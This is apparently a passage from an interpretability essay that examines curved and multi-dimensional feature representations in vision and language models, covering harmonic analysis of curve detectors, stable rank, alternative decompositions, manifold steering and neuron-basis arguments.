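Curve detection in InceptionV1, an image classifier, is a well-studied example. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) described neurons in the network's early layers that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. A later researcher found dictionary entries for orientations that the neurons did not cover. Fel and colleagues then trained a Grassmannian BSF on the same network, with 16 dimensions per block, and found one block that stayed active at every orientation. They rotated synthetic curves through a full turn and decomposed the block's contribution into harmonics. The first three accounted for 59%,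 18% and 12% of its variance, and the rest accounted for 11% combined.

The first harmonic distinguishes all orientations. The second repeats every 180 degrees, and the third every 120 degrees. Fel and colleagues use the second harmonic to explain the older observation that some curve-detecting neurons' responses repeat every 180 degrees.

The extra harmonics also separate nearby orientations. On a plain circle, two curves whose orientations differ by 30 degrees have a cosine similarity of 0.87. With the first three harmonics in the measured proportions, evenly spread over perpendicular planes, the similarity falls to 0.68.

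Any closed curve has harmonics, so their concentration in three is more informative than their presence. Fel and colleagues report that this concentration is far from what a random baseline gives. But a ring of local detectors would produce the same pattern, so harmonics and tiling can be two descriptions of the same responses. If every neuron has the same bump-shaped response around its own preferred orientation, their joint response traces a closed curve, and the shape of the bump sets the strength of each harmonic. A wide bump gives a few strong harmonics, and a narrow one gives many.

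Fel and colleagues regard the large number of dictionary entries for curves as an artefact of the dictionary, not a property of the network. They may be right about the entries, but the curve-detecting neurons are part of the network itself, and they also tile the circle.

### Why stable rank is not intrinsic dimension

With these shares, the stable rank can be as high as about 3.4, even though one angle describes the feature completely and its intrinsic dimension is therefore 1. The stable rank reaches this value if the first harmonic's variance splits evenly over its plane and the planes are perpendicular. The largest variance along any direction is then $0.59/2 = 0.295$ of the total, which gives a stable rank of $1/0.295$. Uneven loops or overlapping planes could only raise the largest variance and so lower the stable rank.

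| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Span dimension | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred circle | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Evenly filled disc | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Circle of radius 1, offset by 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Curve with the InceptionV1 harmonics | 1 | 6 or more | about 3.4 |
| Evenly filled ball | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions, based on the average stable rank of blocks in DINOv3. The InceptionV1 curve would also fall in that range. This is a reasonable conclusion about how many directions carry substantial variance, but it does not show that a typical concept varies in two to four independent ways. Measuring the spread near individual points would better indicate the number of independent ways, because a short stretch of a smooth curve has only one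 main direction, however many harmonics the whole curve has.

### Descriptions that keep more of the shape

The most direct remedy is to make the shape itself the unit. In the *sum of manifolds* that Bhalla and colleagues proposed, an activation is

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i , \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i ,$$

where each $\mathcal{M}_i$ is a curve or surface. This keeps the additive structure and excludes positions that the feature never takes, such as the centre of the weekday circle. It also leaves fewer unknowns. Twenty active curves have 20 positions to find, while 20 active six-dimensional blocks have 120 coordinates. The cost is that a method must learn every shape as well as which ones are active, and it only ever observes their sums. BSFs avoid this by learning the subspace first and examining the shape afterwards. That works when the span is small, but a curve with many harmonics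 may not fit in any block of practical size.

*Local affine regions* approximate a curve by short flat pieces, each with its own centre. A mixture of factor analyzers takes this approach, which handles offsets without an extra dimension. A single curve needs relatively few pieces. Covering a circle to within 10% of its radius takes five line segments with free centres, compared with 16 lines through the origin when one direction is active at a time. For an error of 1%, it takes 16 segments or 158 lines. Sums of features are still a weakness, because every combination of pieces needs its own region. Two independent circles of five pieces each need 25 regions, and four need 625.

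Local pieces can also describe how to read a value from a curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model's predictions came to match that distribution. As the mean varied from 300 to 700 with a standard deviation of 100, the activations traced a curve. Linear classifiers identified which of nine means was in use with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. Yet a classifier trained to separate 300 from 350 worked only on nearby pairs of means. Neighbouring classifiers had similar directions, and interpolating between them approximated the classifier for a mean in between. The set therefore behaves like one continuous readout of the mean, but it doesn't describe where the activations lie.

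*Convex regions* set boundaries instead of following a curve. In their work on DINOv2, Fel and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum of weighted averages,

$$x = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{hj}\, v_{hj}, \qquad \alpha_{hj} \geq 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_{hj} = 1 ,$$

where the $v_{hj}$ are landmarks. One average might place an image patch near "rabbit" among animals, another near "brown" among colours, and a third near "fluffy" among textures. Each average stays within a polytope, a solid with flat sides whose corners are landmarks. A subspace would let the brown component grow without limit. Because the weights add up to 1, the region also has its own offset.

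A drawback of convex regions is that they have no holes. The region around the seven weekdays is a filled heptagon, so it includes the empty centre. The landmarks are also not unique, because adding a vector to every animal landmark and subtracting the same vector from every colour landmark leaves all the sums unchanged.

Fel and colleagues motivate the proposal with attention, since each head outputs a weighted average of vectors and the heads' outputs are added together. But those vectors depend on the image, so attention alone does not produce a fixed set of landmarks. They also found that the patches of one image form a connected, low-dimensional set even after they removed information about position, but smooth curves or surfaces would also fit that finding.

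Finally, a researcher can *fit an explicit map* inside a block. Fel and colleagues trained 16-dimensional blocks for SDXL, an image generator, and fitted a Kohonen map to the points in one block at a time. A Kohonen map is a grid whose nodes move towards the data while neighbouring nodes stay close together. The researchers set the block's contribution to each node in turn and generated an image each time. For hats, the brim angle, crown shape and orientation changed gradually across the grid.

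The map lets researchers use the inside of a block without labels, but they have to choose the map's form. A flat grid has to cut or fold a closed loop, and the axes of the hat grid had no separate meanings. The evidence is also mostly visual. Fel and colleagues use their assumptions to argue that moving within the dense parts of a block keeps images realistic.

### Steering along a curve

The path matters when researchers change an activation gradually. A circle and the straight line between two of its points lie in the same plane, so the subspace does not determine which path to take. Suppose we move an activation in a straight line from Tuesday to Friday across the weekday circle. Its angle turns by 154 degrees, and 82 of those degrees fall in the middle fifth of the path, where its distance from the centre is below 30% of the radius, so it passes Wednesday and Thursday quickly and at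 low strength.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which day is four days after Monday, and gave it similar tasks for months, letters and ages. For each answer they averaged the activations at layer 28, then drew a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the averages. They replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points in turn along either the curve or a straight line. Probability moved through the intermediate answers in order along the curve, but along the line it jumped between answers that were not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single answer in the set.

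They also fitted a curve to the model's output probabilities and compared distances between answers. The table gives the correlation with distance along this output curve.

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

A plain circle would not produce such a gap. When values are evenly spaced on a circle, straight-line distances correlate with distances along the circle at 0.99 for seven days and 0.97 for twelve months. The months at layer 28 must therefore lie on a more contorted curve or at uneven intervals. Either is plausible so late in the network, where the model has already computed its answer and has to keep neighbouring months apart to output the right one.

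The steering result partly follows from how the paths were constructed. The curve from Tuesday to Friday passes through the average activations for Wednesday and Thursday, while the straight line uses only the two ends. Straight segments joining the same four averages might have worked nearly as well. The reverse experiment is more convincing. Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve. The search could have found a different path to the same outputs, but the path it found bent in the same way as the activation curve.

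Sarfati and colleagues found a similar problem with straight lines. When they moved final-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards 700, the predictions near 500 had the right mean but were spread too widely. Following a spline instead kept the spread closer to 100. A straight path could in principle have worked for this task, because averaging the log-probabilities of two normal distributions with equal spread gives a normal distribution halfway between them with the same spread.

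However, the model also makes wide predictions without steering. When the numbers in the prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, its predictions became wide and took about 300 numbers to settle. A straight path may therefore leave the curve for a fixed spread and still pass through states that resemble ordinary uncertainty, so whether it leaves the shape depends on which shape the researcher has fitted.

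Curved paths can sometimes be found without labelled intermediate values. *Curveball Steering* (2026) uses kernel PCA, a nonlinear form of principal component analysis, to steer broad behaviours such as a model's willingness to accept correction, and it outperforms linear steering in some cases. In one Llama model, the best steering direction varied across the activation space, and the curved method adapted its step size to the starting position. This supports adjusting the steering locally, but a set of separate local directions could also do that.

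### Simpler units

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that the basic units are single directions rather than more elaborate shapes. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 directions had matches in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072. Their proof that the best dictionary is unique assumes that every combination of features up to a fixed size occurs. Directions that tile one curve violate this assumption, since a Tuesday direction and a Friday direction, for example, are rarely active together. The stable 70% is therefore good evidence for many one-dimensional features, but it does not rule out curved ones.

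Cammarata goes further and argues that the network's own neurons are already understandable. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that counted positive and negative activations separately, roughly 90% had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested a related Qwen model that activates only some groups of neurons for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. An earlier paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder directions.

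A sparse set of neurons can still be large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, a person would still need some way to describe large groups of them.

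Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. The combined output of a group of neurons therefore lies in the subspace spanned by their vectors. That output can trace a curve even when each neuron in the group has a clear role.

For example, a curve detector in InceptionV1 that responds most strongly to curves at 45 degrees has one clear purpose and would pass Cammarata's test. But it responds about equally to curves at 35 and 55 degrees, so identifying the orientation takes at least one more neuron. Because tiling would produce many such neurons, a high share of single-purpose neurons doesn't count against the subspace claim. It does weaken one assumption behind block dictionaries, that no basis within a subspace is special. Each neuron applies its nonlinear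 function separately, so the neurons' axes are special within a neuron layer, and rotating a block's basis would hide them.

A feature can be spread over many neurons and still be one-dimensional. If a hundred neurons always rise and fall together, their joint output stays on one line. Shone and Dunlap found in Part 1 that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If each concept varies on its own, the group is a collection of one-dimensional features. In a multi-dimensional feature, the neurons' activations would depend on one another as the two coordinates of a weekday do. Labels for individual neurons don't show this dependence.
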